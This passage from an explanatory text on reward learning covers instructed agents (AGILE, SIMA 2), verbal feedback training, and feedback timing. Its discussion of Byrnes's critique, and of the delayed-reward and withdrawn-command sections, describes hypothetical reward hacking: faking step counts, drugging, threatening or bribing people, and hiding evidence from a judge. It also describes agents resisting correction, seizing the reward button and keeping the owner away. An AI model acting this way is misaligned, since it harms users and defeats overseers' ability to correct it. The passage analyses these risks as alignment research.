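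The researchers tested AGILE in a small grid world where the agent can pick up coloured blocks and put them down. One set of 990 commands concerned spatial relations, such as a red circle above a blue square. The commands were mostly strings in a formal language rather than English. AGILE succeeded in 99.5 per cent of attempts, against 99.9 for the best agent trained on a hand-written reward, and did equally well on commands held out of training. However, it reached only 60 per cent with 8,000 examples, and the best results took more than 100,000.

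The researchers deliberately wrote no reward function for a second set of commands, which named shapes to build, and instead judged 200 final arrangements by eye. The agent had built the right shape in 58 per cent of them. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, but only 24 per cent of the time when four extra blocks of another colour were in the way.

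Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that knowing what a command asks for carries over to new situations better than knowing how to do it. To test this, they made all red squares immovable after training, though nearly every command could still be carried out. Success on commands involving red squares fell from 98 to 52 per cent. They then trained the agent further using rewards from the old D, which they kept fixed, and success rose to 69.3 per cent. D therefore still gave useful rewards after the physics changed, although the agent recovered less than half of what it had lost.

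### Instructions and rewards in SIMA 2

Later researchers mostly stopped training a judge from scratch for one small environment. Some compared a numerical encoding of the instruction with an encoding of the camera image and rewarded a close match. Others used large pretrained models to compare attempts, write code for a reward function, or estimate whether the agent had completed the task.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that combines several of these sources of reward. SIMA 2 is a version of the company's Gemini model that plays 3D video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. It first learns by imitating human players. In some of the recordings, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so the instructions came before the actions.

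In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, a program provides the reward. Each training task consists of a starting point in a game, a written instruction and a verification function, which checks whether the agent has followed the instruction. People proposed most of the tasks by exploring from a random point in a game and suggesting what a player could do there. Some tasks include extra rewards to make the agent easier to control. In terms of R(s, a, c), the developers have a long list of commands, each with its own check, and nobody has a general formula for every c.

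Commercial games don't expose their internal state, so the team's test suite uses a program that reads the text on the screen, looking for a message that the player has collected wood, for instance. The team tightened these tests after the first SIMA. For some tasks the message must now stay on the screen for several seconds, and for others the agent fails if it keeps acting too long after finishing. Without such rules, an agent could pass by accidentally opening the right menu while trying to do something else.

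When nobody has written a check for whether a task succeeded, a model can score the agent instead. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that the team had kept out of the earlier training, one Gemini model proposes tasks and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted effort. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. This judge is similar to AGILE's D, except that it can interpret a command like "extinguish the campfire" from the start. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, the agent averaged above 50 on a fixed set of tasks and sometimes outscored the human recordings. However, those results are also the judge's scores, so the agent could have improved partly by learning which behavior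 the judge scores highly.

SIMA 2 also illustrates the difference between understanding a command and carrying it out. Gemini models that had not been trained on game actions understood the instructions, but the small version completed 3.2 per cent of the tasks and the large one 7.0 per cent.

### "Improve my fitness"

A finished campfire is easy to recognise, but many things people want take months and have no single finished state. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a way to reward an agent for pursuing such goals.

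"Welcome to the Era of Experience" criticizes current training because people judge an agent's answers before anyone knows what they lead to. An expert might approve an exercise plan that makes nobody fitter, and an agent that depends on this approval can't discover a better plan that the expert fails to appreciate. The paper calls for "grounded" rewards, which are measured from consequences in the world. People can still provide these rewards, for example by reporting that a cake they ate tasted good, but not by merely approving of the recipe.

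No single measurement suits every request, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user says "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might return exam results. The user can also report how satisfied she is, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton call this optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals as the lower-level goal. A little human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning without human involvement. They describe the proposal in a few paragraphs, report no experiment, and call it "one approach" among possible others.

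Byrnes replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that each of these measurements can rise without the user getting fitter. The agent could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user so that she sleeps longer. It could also threaten her into exercising and stop her from switching it off. In the Spanish learner's case, it could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam.

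Adjusting the network may not help. Suppose the reward for a day is w₁ times the steps in thousands plus w₂ times the hours of sleep, and both weights are 1. A day with 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep earns 15. If the tracker spends the day on a paint shaker and registers 60,000 steps, the day earns 67. The user complains, and the network cuts w₁ to 0.1. The day of real walking now earns 7.8 and the paint-shaker day earns 13. The paint-shaker day earns more whenever w₁ is positive. Setting w₁ to 0 removes the trick, but it also removes any reward for getting the user to walk, and it still makes 14 drugged hours of sleep worth twice as much as 7 natural ones. Byrnes compares choosing among 100 such weights to choosing how to move about in a snake pit, where choosing cleverly makes no difference if every option is bad.

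The network need not be a weighted sum. It also receives the user's side of the conversation, and could learn to rate a day as bad when the user is furious, whatever the tracker reads. Byrnes answers that the agent can then get more reward by pressuring her into positive feedback, or by changing her so that she gives it.

Silver and Sutton had already allowed for bad reward functions in their chapter. They expect that people can often correct a bad reward function gradually, by trial and error. An agent told to make paperclips would not have to consume the Earth, because signs of human concern would change its reward long before that. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver also said he did not claim to have the answers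 and the problem needed an enormous amount of research.

How well this answer works depends mostly on the agent. It works well for one that can do little harm in a day. A user who finds the tracker on the paint shaker can complain, and has lost only an afternoon's data. Byrnes agrees that developers can fix today's agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again, and he expects this to keep working for some time. His objection concerns an agent that plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, and so hides what it is doing or makes itself hard to switch off. He also expects such an agent to be indifferent to people, but that is a separate argument. The paperclip example assumes that people remain free to object and that their objections still affect the reward function, and Silver and Sutton don't explain what would keep this true. Byrnes invites readers to write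 down a reward function and promises to find the flaw. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't prove that every possible reward function fails.

Commands that cover a shorter period would help somewhat. Byrnes grants that "improve my fitness over the next hour" gives an agent much less reason to take control of the user's life. But such a short limit also rules out the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want from the method.

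A judge like the one in SIMA 2 might help too. Byrnes stresses that a reward function is source code, not natural language, but a model given the command "improve my fitness" and a video of a fitness tracker on a paint shaker would probably give a low score. The agent could still raise its score by keeping the shaker out of the video. Byrnes similarly argues that putting any learning system inside the reward function changes how the agent games the reward but doesn't stop it from doing so.

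### Ambiguous, conflicting and withdrawn commands

Writing the reward as R(s, a, c) assumes that each command picks out one reward function, but commands in ordinary speech are often ambiguous. Even in a grid world, it is unclear whether a block in the top right corner is "above" one in the bottom left. Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that "above" meant the square immediately above, and AGILE had to learn this from the examples.

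The method of MacGlashan and colleagues handles ambiguity better because it keeps a probability for each possible meaning. Suppose "put the mugs away" means the cupboard with probability 0.6 and the dishwasher with probability 0.4. The robot heads for the cupboard and the owner scolds it. With the feedback probabilities from their main experiment, the dishwasher's probability rises to 0.86 and the robot turns round. But if the cupboard is directly above the dishwasher, the robot's first steps are right under both meanings, so feedback can't distinguish them until the robot reaches for a door.

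The robot could also ask which cupboard the owner means, as SIMA 2 sometimes asks users to clarify ambiguous requests. If the right cupboard earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, a guess that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average, so asking is better when the penalty for interrupting the owner is less than 0.4. Whether the robot learns to ask therefore depends on the reward function setting a sensible penalty for interruptions.

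Earlier instructions can change the meaning of later ones. In one demonstration, the SIMA Team told SIMA 2, working with a larger Gemini model, to do the opposite of whatever they said from then on. When told to go right, it went left. When the user said at the end that it was nice to play, the agent answered that it had not enjoyed playing with them at all. So c has to include the whole conversation. The demonstration also leaves open what such an agent should do when the user says "stop".

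The formula takes only one command, c, so it doesn't specify what to reward when two people give contrary commands. Each of the systems above also works on one current instruction at a time, and Silver and Sutton write of "the user" in the singular. Suppose one person tells the robot to put the jigsaw in its box and another tells it to lay the jigsaw out on the table. If the designer adds the two rewards together and each is given on completion, the robot can earn both repeatedly by boxing the jigsaw and laying it out again. If the most recent command takes priority, each person has a reason to keep repeating theirs. Ranking the two people would settle the conflict, but the ranking has to come from something other than their commands.

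A command withdrawn halfway is harder still, because the robot loses reward it expected. Suppose the robot has washed half the mugs, its situation is worth 0.9 under the current command, and the owner says "never mind". Nothing is left to earn, so the next state is worth 0. If the algorithm keeps learning across the change, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, the same as if the robot had dropped the mugs. After enough repetitions, the value function assigns a low value to the owner walking into the kitchen. A robot that plans would then favour plans in which she stays out until it has finished, which is a mild version of Byrnes's agent that prevents the user from changing its goals.

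SIMA 2's tests with several instructions don't cover this case, because the next instruction arrives only after the agent has finished the previous task. A designer could leave the interrupted step out of the training data, so that the robot learns nothing about value from "never mind". Or she could give the robot a reward of 0.9 for stopping, which brings the error to zero. The reward has to be close to 0.9, because at 0.5 the robot is still worse off when interrupted, and at 1.5 it does better by starting to wash the mugs and getting the owner to call it off.

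## Spoken and written feedback as a training signal

A robot clears a table by boxing a half-finished jigsaw, and its owner says, "Good, but ask me first next time." She approves of the clear table, objects to how the robot cleared it, and adds a rule for the future. Her comment gives the robot more information than pressing a reward button would, and because the task is over, it isn't an instruction about what to do now.

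### Praise, complaint, correction and advice

Remarks made after an act differ in how much they leave the learner to work out:

| Kind | Example | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Good job" | The act was good, for some reason |
| Complaint | "Not like that" | The act was bad, with no alternative |
| Correction | "You should have asked me" | A better act for the same situation |
| Advice | "Ask before you move a jigsaw" | A rule for later situations |

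The owner's sentence contains praise, a mild complaint and advice, and it implies a correction, since the robot should have asked this time too. It is unclear whether she wants the robot to ask only about jigsaws or about anything someone has left unfinished.

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) distinguish evaluative feedback from imperative feedback, which names something the agent should have done, and descriptive feedback, which states what the teacher likes or dislikes.

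Many real remarks are less direct. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used a language model to sort customers' reactions to Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They kept 8,249 reactions that could guide a better answer. In 673, customers openly criticised the assistant for ignoring a stated requirement. In 1,987, they rejected the suggestions without indicating what would be better, and in 176 they compared products. In the other 5,413, they added a requirement that the assistant could have worked out from their profile, the conversation or common sense, which may sound like simply the next request.

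### What one number leaves out

Suppose the designer converts the owner's sentence into a reward of 0.6. If boxing the jigsaw is worth a and failing to ask is worth b, the algorithm learns only that a + b = 0.6. That fits a = 1 and b = −0.4, which is roughly what the owner meant, but it also fits a = 0.6 and b = 0, which would mean that asking makes no difference. If the robot's attempts earn 0.5 on average, this attempt has an advantage of 0.1, so an algorithm that uses the advantage makes every part of the attempt more likely, including the failure to ask.

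More attempts would help the algorithm distinguish the two. If the robot happened to ask first and earned 1, the algorithm could compare that reward with 0.6. But the robot would have to discover asking on its own, even though the owner has already told it to ask.

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how a critic could give the same score of 0.8 to a redundant but correct answer and to a compact one full of typos, though the two need different fixes. Some remarks, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious score. Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare, because critics praise answers to simple maths problems more readily than answers to hard programming problems.

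Numerical feedback is easy to collect, but it loses the wording of spoken or written feedback. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rank training methods by how much of that wording they keep, from training on whole critiques to preference comparisons, which record only which answer won. They think the loss is increasingly worth accepting because language models can now produce such judgments in large numbers.

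### Changing the weights or only the context

A language model can also use a remark without training. The remark becomes part of the model's context, the text it processes to produce its next output. This may change the model's behavior immediately, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same.

Tayal and colleagues build their survey on this difference, sorting methods by when the words take effect. Words can define the task beforehand, as commands do. They can guide the agent while it works, without changing its weights, or they can change the weights through training. The term "verbal reinforcement learning" comes from a 2023 paper by Shinn and colleagues about agents that write down reflections on their failures and reread them later. That method belongs to the second group, but Tayal and colleagues extend the term to all three.

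The same sentence can therefore have different effects, depending on how the robot stores it. If the robot saves the note "ask before boxing jigsaws" to a file, the owner can read, edit or delete it, but the note works only when the robot retrieves it. If training changes the robot's weights instead, the robot doesn't need to retrieve a note, but the habit is hard to find or remove.

### Inferring a reward function from remarks

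The method of Sumers and colleagues treats a remark as evidence about what the teacher wants. They assume that the teacher's reward function is a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as "a mug is in the dishwasher". The learner has to estimate the weights, w, from the sentiment of each remark:

ζ = f · w + noise

Here ζ (zeta) is how positive or negative the remark is, and f lists the features the remark is about. For evaluative feedback, f contains counts of the features of what the agent just did, and for imperative feedback, of what it should have done. For descriptive feedback, f marks the features the teacher mentioned. The researchers scale f so that its entries add up to 1.

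Suppose the robot loads a mug and boxes the jigsaw, and the owner says "Great", which a sentiment analyser scores at +10. The remark is evaluative, so f is ½ for each feature. The study starts with a variance of 25 for each weight, which means each weight probably lies between −10 and 10, and a small noise variance of ½. Under these assumptions, the best estimate for both the mug and the jigsaw becomes 9.6. Then she adds, "I don't like the jigsaw in its box", which scores −10. This remark is descriptive and concerns only the jigsaw. The estimate for boxing the jigsaw falls to −9.3, and the estimate for loading the mug rises to 27.1 because her earlier praise must have been for the mug if she dislikes a boxed jigsaw.

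"Good, but ask me first next time" is harder to interpret. The simplest version of the method, the "literal" learner, splits messages at punctuation, so it would treat "Good" and "but ask me first next time" as two remarks. The second contains no obviously positive or negative word. If the analyser scores it at 0, the 0 counts as evidence in the regression that asking is worth nothing. A "pragmatic" learner assumes that a teacher who mentions something without judging it favours it, so it replaces the 0 with +15. It also gradually lowers the weights of features the teacher doesn't mention, on the assumption that people talk about what matters.

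Sumers and colleagues paired up 208 people online to collect natural remarks. In each pair, a learner steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds at a time, collecting coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. A teacher, who could see what each shape was worth, sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Teachers gave evaluative feedback in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34 per cent and imperative feedback in 6 per cent. They tended to describe which objects were valuable at first, then moved to plain praise as the learner improved.

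The researchers then recruited 148 more people to teach three artificial learners: the literal one, the pragmatic one, and a small neural network trained on the earlier conversations to predict the teacher's reward function. Over the ten rounds, the pragmatic learner averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score, the neural network 35.0% and the literal learner 34.7%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, with the advantage of seeing their score after every round. Two rough assumptions about how people talk brought a simple regression close to human performance, at least in a game with nine kinds of object and a predictable vocabulary.

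The pragmatic learner's score also depended on the kind of feedback. In a separate test on remarks drawn from the whole collection, it scored 58.2 when it learned from descriptive feedback alone, 50.4 from evaluative and 31.7 from imperative. An imperative remark such as "top left would have been better" recommends a corner with several objects in it, so the learner still has to guess which of them the teacher meant.

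In this method, the remarks change the learner's estimate of w, which the agent then uses to plan. Even the neural network's weights stay fixed once a new teacher starts giving feedback.

### Training a model to earn a given remark

Luo and colleagues do without a separate reward function. They train a language model to produce the kind of answer that would draw a particular remark, and then ask it for answers that would draw praise. If x is the question, o the answer and c the remark, their feedback-conditional policy aims at

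π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

A model conditioned on a remark gives each answer in proportion to how often the original model gives it, multiplied by how often that answer would draw the remark. Suppose a robot asks before boxing a jigsaw 20 per cent of the time. Its owner says "Good, thanks for asking" after half of the attempts in which it asked and, absent-mindedly, after 5 per cent of the others. The products are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for asking and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for not asking, so a robot conditioned on this remark asks first 0.1/0.14, or about 71 per cent, of the time.

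Training has an offline and an online stage. In the offline stage, the original model writes eight answers to each question. The researchers drop questions where all eight are right or all eight are wrong. For each remaining question, they pick one right and one wrong answer and have another model comment on each. They then put each comment in front of the question and train the original model to reproduce the answer that received the comment. Bad answers are useful because the model learns them as examples of what draws bad comments.

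During online training, the model receives a question preceded by a positive comment and writes new answers. The critic comments on each answer, and the model trains on the answer with the critic's comment in place of the original one. For example, if the original comment was "correct and concise" but the critic writes that the reasoning is incoherent, the answer becomes an example of incoherent reasoning.

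The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the critic. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 27.0 per cent before training, 28.8 after the offline stage and 38.7 after the online stage. Group relative policy optimisation, using numerical scores from the same critic, reached 38.4. In a comparison with slightly different settings, accuracy was 2.5 points lower with comments in the style of an ordinary user instead of a professional reviewer, but still 5.8 points above the model's starting level.

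The content of the comment affects the model's answers. On one of the mathematics tests, the model answered 68.5 per cent of questions correctly after a fully positive comment and 17.1 per cent after a fully negative one. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code to 74.3 per cent. But when the positive comments included praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, received more such praise, trained on those answers and wrote even shorter ones. The researchers had to filter out comments about length.

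In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the offline stage checks which answers are correct, and the critic's numerical scores determine which comments count as positive, although they present the method as working without verifiers, scores or filtering. Their derivation also shows that conditioning on praise gives the same policy as maximising a reward of log p(c | x, o) with a Kullback-Leibler penalty. The method therefore still has an implicit numerical reward, which measures how likely an answer is to draw praise, whatever the reason for the praise.

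The words work in both places here. Training changes the weights, and afterwards a comment in the context selects the behaviour.

### Labelling stretches of a long session

Feedback on a coding session is harder to match to a specific result than a comment on one short answer, because the agent may handle several requests in the session and the user may like only some of the results. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's model developers train on this kind of feedback. Annotators mark each span of a session as positive, neutral or negative, where a span is everything the agent wrote in response to one complete request.

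One way to use the labels is to imitate recorded sessions but give less weight to negative spans. The results depended heavily on the weight chosen. With all spans weighted equally, the agent solved an average of 41.8 per cent of tasks on three versions of SWE-bench, a test that asks agents to repair real software. The average rose to 44.4 per cent with a weight of 0.8 on negative spans, but fell to 35.1 per cent with a weight of 0.5 and to 37.2 per cent when negative spans were ignored. Even the work that users disliked apparently contained a lot worth imitating.

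Lower weights only make the model imitate bad spans less. To push it away from them, the team adapted a method called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs. For each span S, the algorithm computes

r(S) = Σ log [π(token) / π_ref(token)]

which adds up, over the tokens in the span, how much more probable the model now makes them than the model it started from. Training pushes r(S) above a running average for positive spans and below it for negative ones, and the model simply imitates neutral spans. This solved 59.8 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, against 54.2 for plain imitation, and 28.1 against 14.8 on an internal test. A language-model judge also compared behaviour on the tasks that the agents failed to solve. Scores for efficiency were 34.5 per cent higher, and scores for communicating with the user were 26.5 per cent higher.

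Labels on spans improve credit assignment, and training on them changes the agent's weights. But annotators can only mark each span as positive, neutral or negative. In the jigsaw episode, they can't use any of these labels to tell the robot to ask.

### Scoring a reply again with hindsight

Two other studies from 2026 keep more of the content by letting the model read the user's remark and assess its own earlier reply. The model first writes a reply as the "student". The same model then acts as the "teacher", with the remark as extra context. The teacher goes through the student's reply token by token, without writing a new one, and computes the probability it would now give each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model is more likely to reply well next time without needing the feedback first.

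Suppose the robot's planner begins its reply with "Done" with probability 0.7 and with "Shall" (as in "Shall I box the jigsaw?") with probability 0.1. After it reads "ask me first next time", these probabilities would change to 0.2 and 0.6. The differences in log-probability are ln(0.2/0.7) = −1.25 for "Done" and ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 for "Shall". The robot therefore gets a separate training signal for each word, which raises or lowers that word's probability depending on what the owner wanted, whereas a single reward would have raised or lowered the probability of the entire reply.

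Zhang and colleagues applied this to the shopping assistant. The teacher saw the original reply, the customer's reaction, its category and a short explanation that a language model had written. The researchers also trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on purchases, where the reward depended on how high the assistant ranked the item that the customer eventually bought. The two signals taught different things:

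| Training of Qwen3-8B | Purchased item ranked first | Reply resolved the customer's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.4% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Remarks | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then remarks | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Training on purchases mostly improved the ranking, while training on remarks mostly improved the replies. With both kinds of training, the success rate of replies rose most where the customer had revealed a previously unstated requirement, from 46.1 to 53.3 per cent. This excludes product comparisons, which had only 17 test cases. Where the customer had rejected everything without explanation, the success rate rose from 78 to 80 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this the hardest category, but its success rate may be high because the judge had no specific demand to check.

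The last column calls for some caution because the same language model sorted the customers' remarks and judged the new replies. In one published example, a customer wants clothes that can arrive the same day, and the original reply offers sets that would arrive the next day. The trained assistant recommends some of the same brands and adds that they qualify for express delivery, and the judge counts the complaint as resolved. The example doesn't show that the clothes could have arrived that day.

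*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines hindsight with an ordinary score to train a personal agent while people use it. A separate judge model reads each user's reply and votes several times on whether the agent's previous turn was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score, while "You should have checked the file first" also produces a short hint, which the teacher reads. The training loss adds the score and hint terms with equal weight.

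The feedback "Good, but ask me first next time" might become a reward of +1 and the hint "ask the user before moving things". The reward would still reinforce everything the robot did, but the hint would discourage the specific words or actions the robot chose instead of asking.

A bad hint can make the teacher differ greatly from the student and destabilise training. The system therefore generates several hints and keeps the one whose teacher's likely tokens overlap most with the student's. It also caps each difference in log-probability. The cap was 1 in the main experiment, which would reduce the 1.79 in the robot example to 1. With a larger model and randomly chosen hints, the agent needed an average of 16.1 sessions to learn its users' preferences, no better than the 15.8 it needed with scores alone. Carefully chosen hints reduced this to about 12.5.

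### Training a grader on an expert's comments

Expert comments are scarce because an expert can read thousands of outputs at most, while training may need about a hundred thousand grades. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had a weaker model, the proxy grader, do most of the grading and used the expert's comments to improve that grader. They tested this on two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert on both tasks.

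Training against the proxy risks over-optimisation, where the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's scores fall. In one version of the method, the expert model turns its comments on ten outputs into a rubric, a written guide for the proxy. For the stories, the researchers generated 20 such rubrics, tested them on 800 outputs that the expert had also graded, and kept the three that best matched the expert's grades. They then trained the writer for 50 steps and had the expert grade about 100 fresh stories. If the expert's scores had dropped by a standard deviation or more, they stopped and collected comments for a new rubric. Otherwise they trained for another 50 steps.

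A second version trains the proxy's weights on the expert's comments and grades, adding new ones at fixed intervals. The smallest run for the stories started with 3,000 graded outputs and added 1,500 at each update, while the largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000.

Ye and Benton measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered. The gap is the difference between the expert's scores for the untrained model and for a model trained directly on the expert's grades. For stories, the gap was 39 points out of 100, so recovering 35 per cent of it means gaining about 14 points.

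| How the proxy used the expert's comments | Stories: gap recovered | Research plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As a rubric in its prompt | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| In its weights, smaller runs | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| In its weights, largest run | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

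The rubric run for stories used about 3,000 expert samples, mostly to choose rubrics and check for over-optimisation. For research plans, the rubric did no better than the proxy's unaided judgment. Both versions changed the writer's weights, but the comments were far more useful when the grader was trained on them than when they were placed in its context.

The study also contains the most direct test of what is lost when feedback is only a single number. For the stories, the researchers trained another proxy on as many expert samples as the largest run used, but gave it only the scores. Over-optimisation set in within 200 steps after every update. When they gave the proxy the expert's comments without the scores, it recovered about 80 per cent of the gap, as much as a proxy trained on the same amount of data with both. This is good evidence that giving a grader the reasons behind a score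 makes it harder to exploit, though Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. A human expert would probably write shorter and less consistent comments than a Claude model does.

### Saved notes against retraining

Wang and colleagues directly compared the two places to store an agent's feedback. Language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who each used the agent for school maths problems. The student disliked formatting that looked like AI, such as bold text and numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted warm comments. None of them stated these preferences in the opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply suited the user in three consecutive sessions. Two of the methods, Mem0 and Cognee, did not change the agent's weights and instead saved information from earlier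 sessions for the agent to read.

| Method | What changes | Sessions, separate model for each user | Sessions, one model for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | Weights | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Scores only | Weights | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | Weights | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Mem0 | Context | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Cognee | Context | 15.1 | 14.9 |

For a single user, retraining was no faster than keeping notes, and for the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Retraining was clearly faster only when the three users shared a model. Hints alone did badly, presumably because many replies contain no correction. Wang and colleagues prefer retraining in the long run because notes take up context every time the agent works.

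Tayal and colleagues point out other weaknesses of notes: a saved mistake keeps causing errors, old notes mislead when circumstances change, and an attacker can plant false ones. Retraining doesn't remove the problem of bad feedback, because a model trained to follow critiques may also learn to follow wrong ones. With either method, the robot needs a way to tell its owner's voice from a voice on the television.

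The three simulated users also had preferences that one agent could satisfy together, since a reply can be warm, detailed and free of bold text. Two households' preferences might conflict. For example, one owner may want the robot to ask before it puts a jigsaw back in its box, while another is tired of its questions. Separate notes for each household can hold both instructions, but a shared set of weights would have to learn which household the robot is in.

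## When feedback is given and how often

An owner who wants her robot to ask before it boxes a jigsaw also has to choose when to give feedback. She can press her button as soon as it asks, or wait until the weekend and check that no pieces are missing. The robot's designer has to decide how far ahead the robot counts future presses, how often it needs them, and whether its values ever stop changing. These choices depend on each other. For example, a long wait gives the owner time to check the result, but only a robot that looks far ahead will work for a press that comes that late.

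### Spreading credit over a late press

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes how TAMER uses delay weighting to account for the trainer's reaction time. The program keeps a list of recent actions, each with a label that starts at 0. When the trainer presses a button to give feedback, the program divides the feedback's value among the actions the trainer could have been responding to and adds each share to that action's label. The shares add up to the full value. Once an action is too old to receive more credit, the program trains its reward model on the action and its final label.

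The size of each share depends on how long the trainer probably took to react. In one set of experiments, Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was reacting to something that happened 0.15 to 0.4 seconds before each press, with every moment in that window equally likely. Suppose the kitchen robot starts a new action every tenth of a second and the owner sends +1. The action that ran from 0.4 to 0.3 seconds before the press and the one after it each get 0.4. The next gets 0.2, because only half of it falls inside the window, and the action in progress when she presses gets nothing. Shares from different presses add up, so several quick presses make a stronger reward.

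The method works only if the window matches the trainer's reaction time. If the owner needs two seconds to find the button, the method credits whatever the robot was doing just before the press. A window of 2.5 seconds would include the right act, but it would split the credit among 25 acts, giving each 0.04. The robot could still learn from many presses, because the act she likes would be in the window every time while the other acts varied. Because the window covers only past acts, the method would also credit those acts with the anticipatory rewards that people gave in Sophie's kitchen.

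### Waiting on purpose

Trainers sometimes want time to evaluate an action before rewarding it. Reading an agent's email properly might take an hour, and Byrnes describes a way to take that hour without delaying the reward from the agent's perspective. The developers pause the agent when it presses "send", score the email, and then restart the agent, which receives the reward immediately and sees no sign that anyone pressed anything. The pause gives the developers time to study the email itself, but not to find out what it leads to.

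In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines a trainer who delays the reward until he has seen the consequences of the agent's actions. The trainer gives an agent a bank account containing $100,000 and promises to press the reward button if he can later withdraw $1 billion. After the withdrawal, he will wait a year before pressing the button and use that time to check for law-breaking "or any other funny business". He alone decides what counts as funny business, so the agent should ask in advance when it is unsure. The trainer needs competent lawyers and accountants, but no special skill at supervising AI. The year also gives the police or an angry public time to find problems that the accountants missed.

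Delay weighting wouldn't work over a year, because the agent might perform millions of acts in that time. Byrnes thinks a planning agent doesn't need it. The trainer first lets the agent experience a few presses of the reward button, with a video feed so that it sees each press just before the reward. The temporal-difference rule then attaches a high value to the sight of someone pressing the button. The agent can plan from there using its world-model, which includes the fact that earning a billion honestly leads to a press. Byrnes compares this to eating one delicious meal at a restaurant, after which a person can book a table and work out the bus route without further training. This method relies on the trainer's promise for credit assignment, so he must have kept his earlier promises.

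The agent also has to be patient. If it makes one decision a day and its discount factor γ is 0.99, a press 365 days away counts 2.6 per cent as much as an immediate one. With γ at 0.999, it counts 69 per cent as much. But an agent patient enough to care about next year's press also has a reason to spend the year hiding evidence or getting hold of the button. Bostrom's schedule of frequent reward tokens instead makes the agent impatient, so that a long plot is worth little to it. Byrnes's example assumes that the agent can't yet brainwash the trainer or steal the button, which he admits is rather implausible for something that can make a billion dollars by itself. He considers the overall plan terrible. Delaying the reward still seems useful against wrongdoing that leaves traces, until the agent can remove them.

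### Reward loops

An agent that looks far ahead can also fail in a much simpler way, without any dishonesty. Suppose the robot can pick up a dirty mug (+1), rinse it (+1) and put it back on the table among the crumbs (−1), then repeat the loop for a net +1 each time. It can instead put the mug in the dishwasher in five steps. The owner rewards each of those steps with +1, and the attempt ends.

One trip round the loop is worth 1 + γ − γ². Repeating it forever is worth (1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³). The path to the dishwasher is worth 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴.

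| γ | Circling forever | Five steps to the dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 34.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | No limit | 5 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the robot keeps circling, even though the owner has praised every step towards the dishwasher and scolded it every time it put the mug back. She would have to add about 30 to the last reward to stop the circling. At γ = 0 the incentive to circle disappears, because the robot compares only the immediate rewards of its actions. Picking up the mug earns 1 whether or not the robot later puts it back. Putting it back earns −1, so the robot prefers any action that earns more.

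People praise more than they scold, as they did in Sophie's kitchen, so some loop in the agent's behavior will probably have a positive total reward. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In two earlier experiments that they re-examined, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers had Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines in a game.

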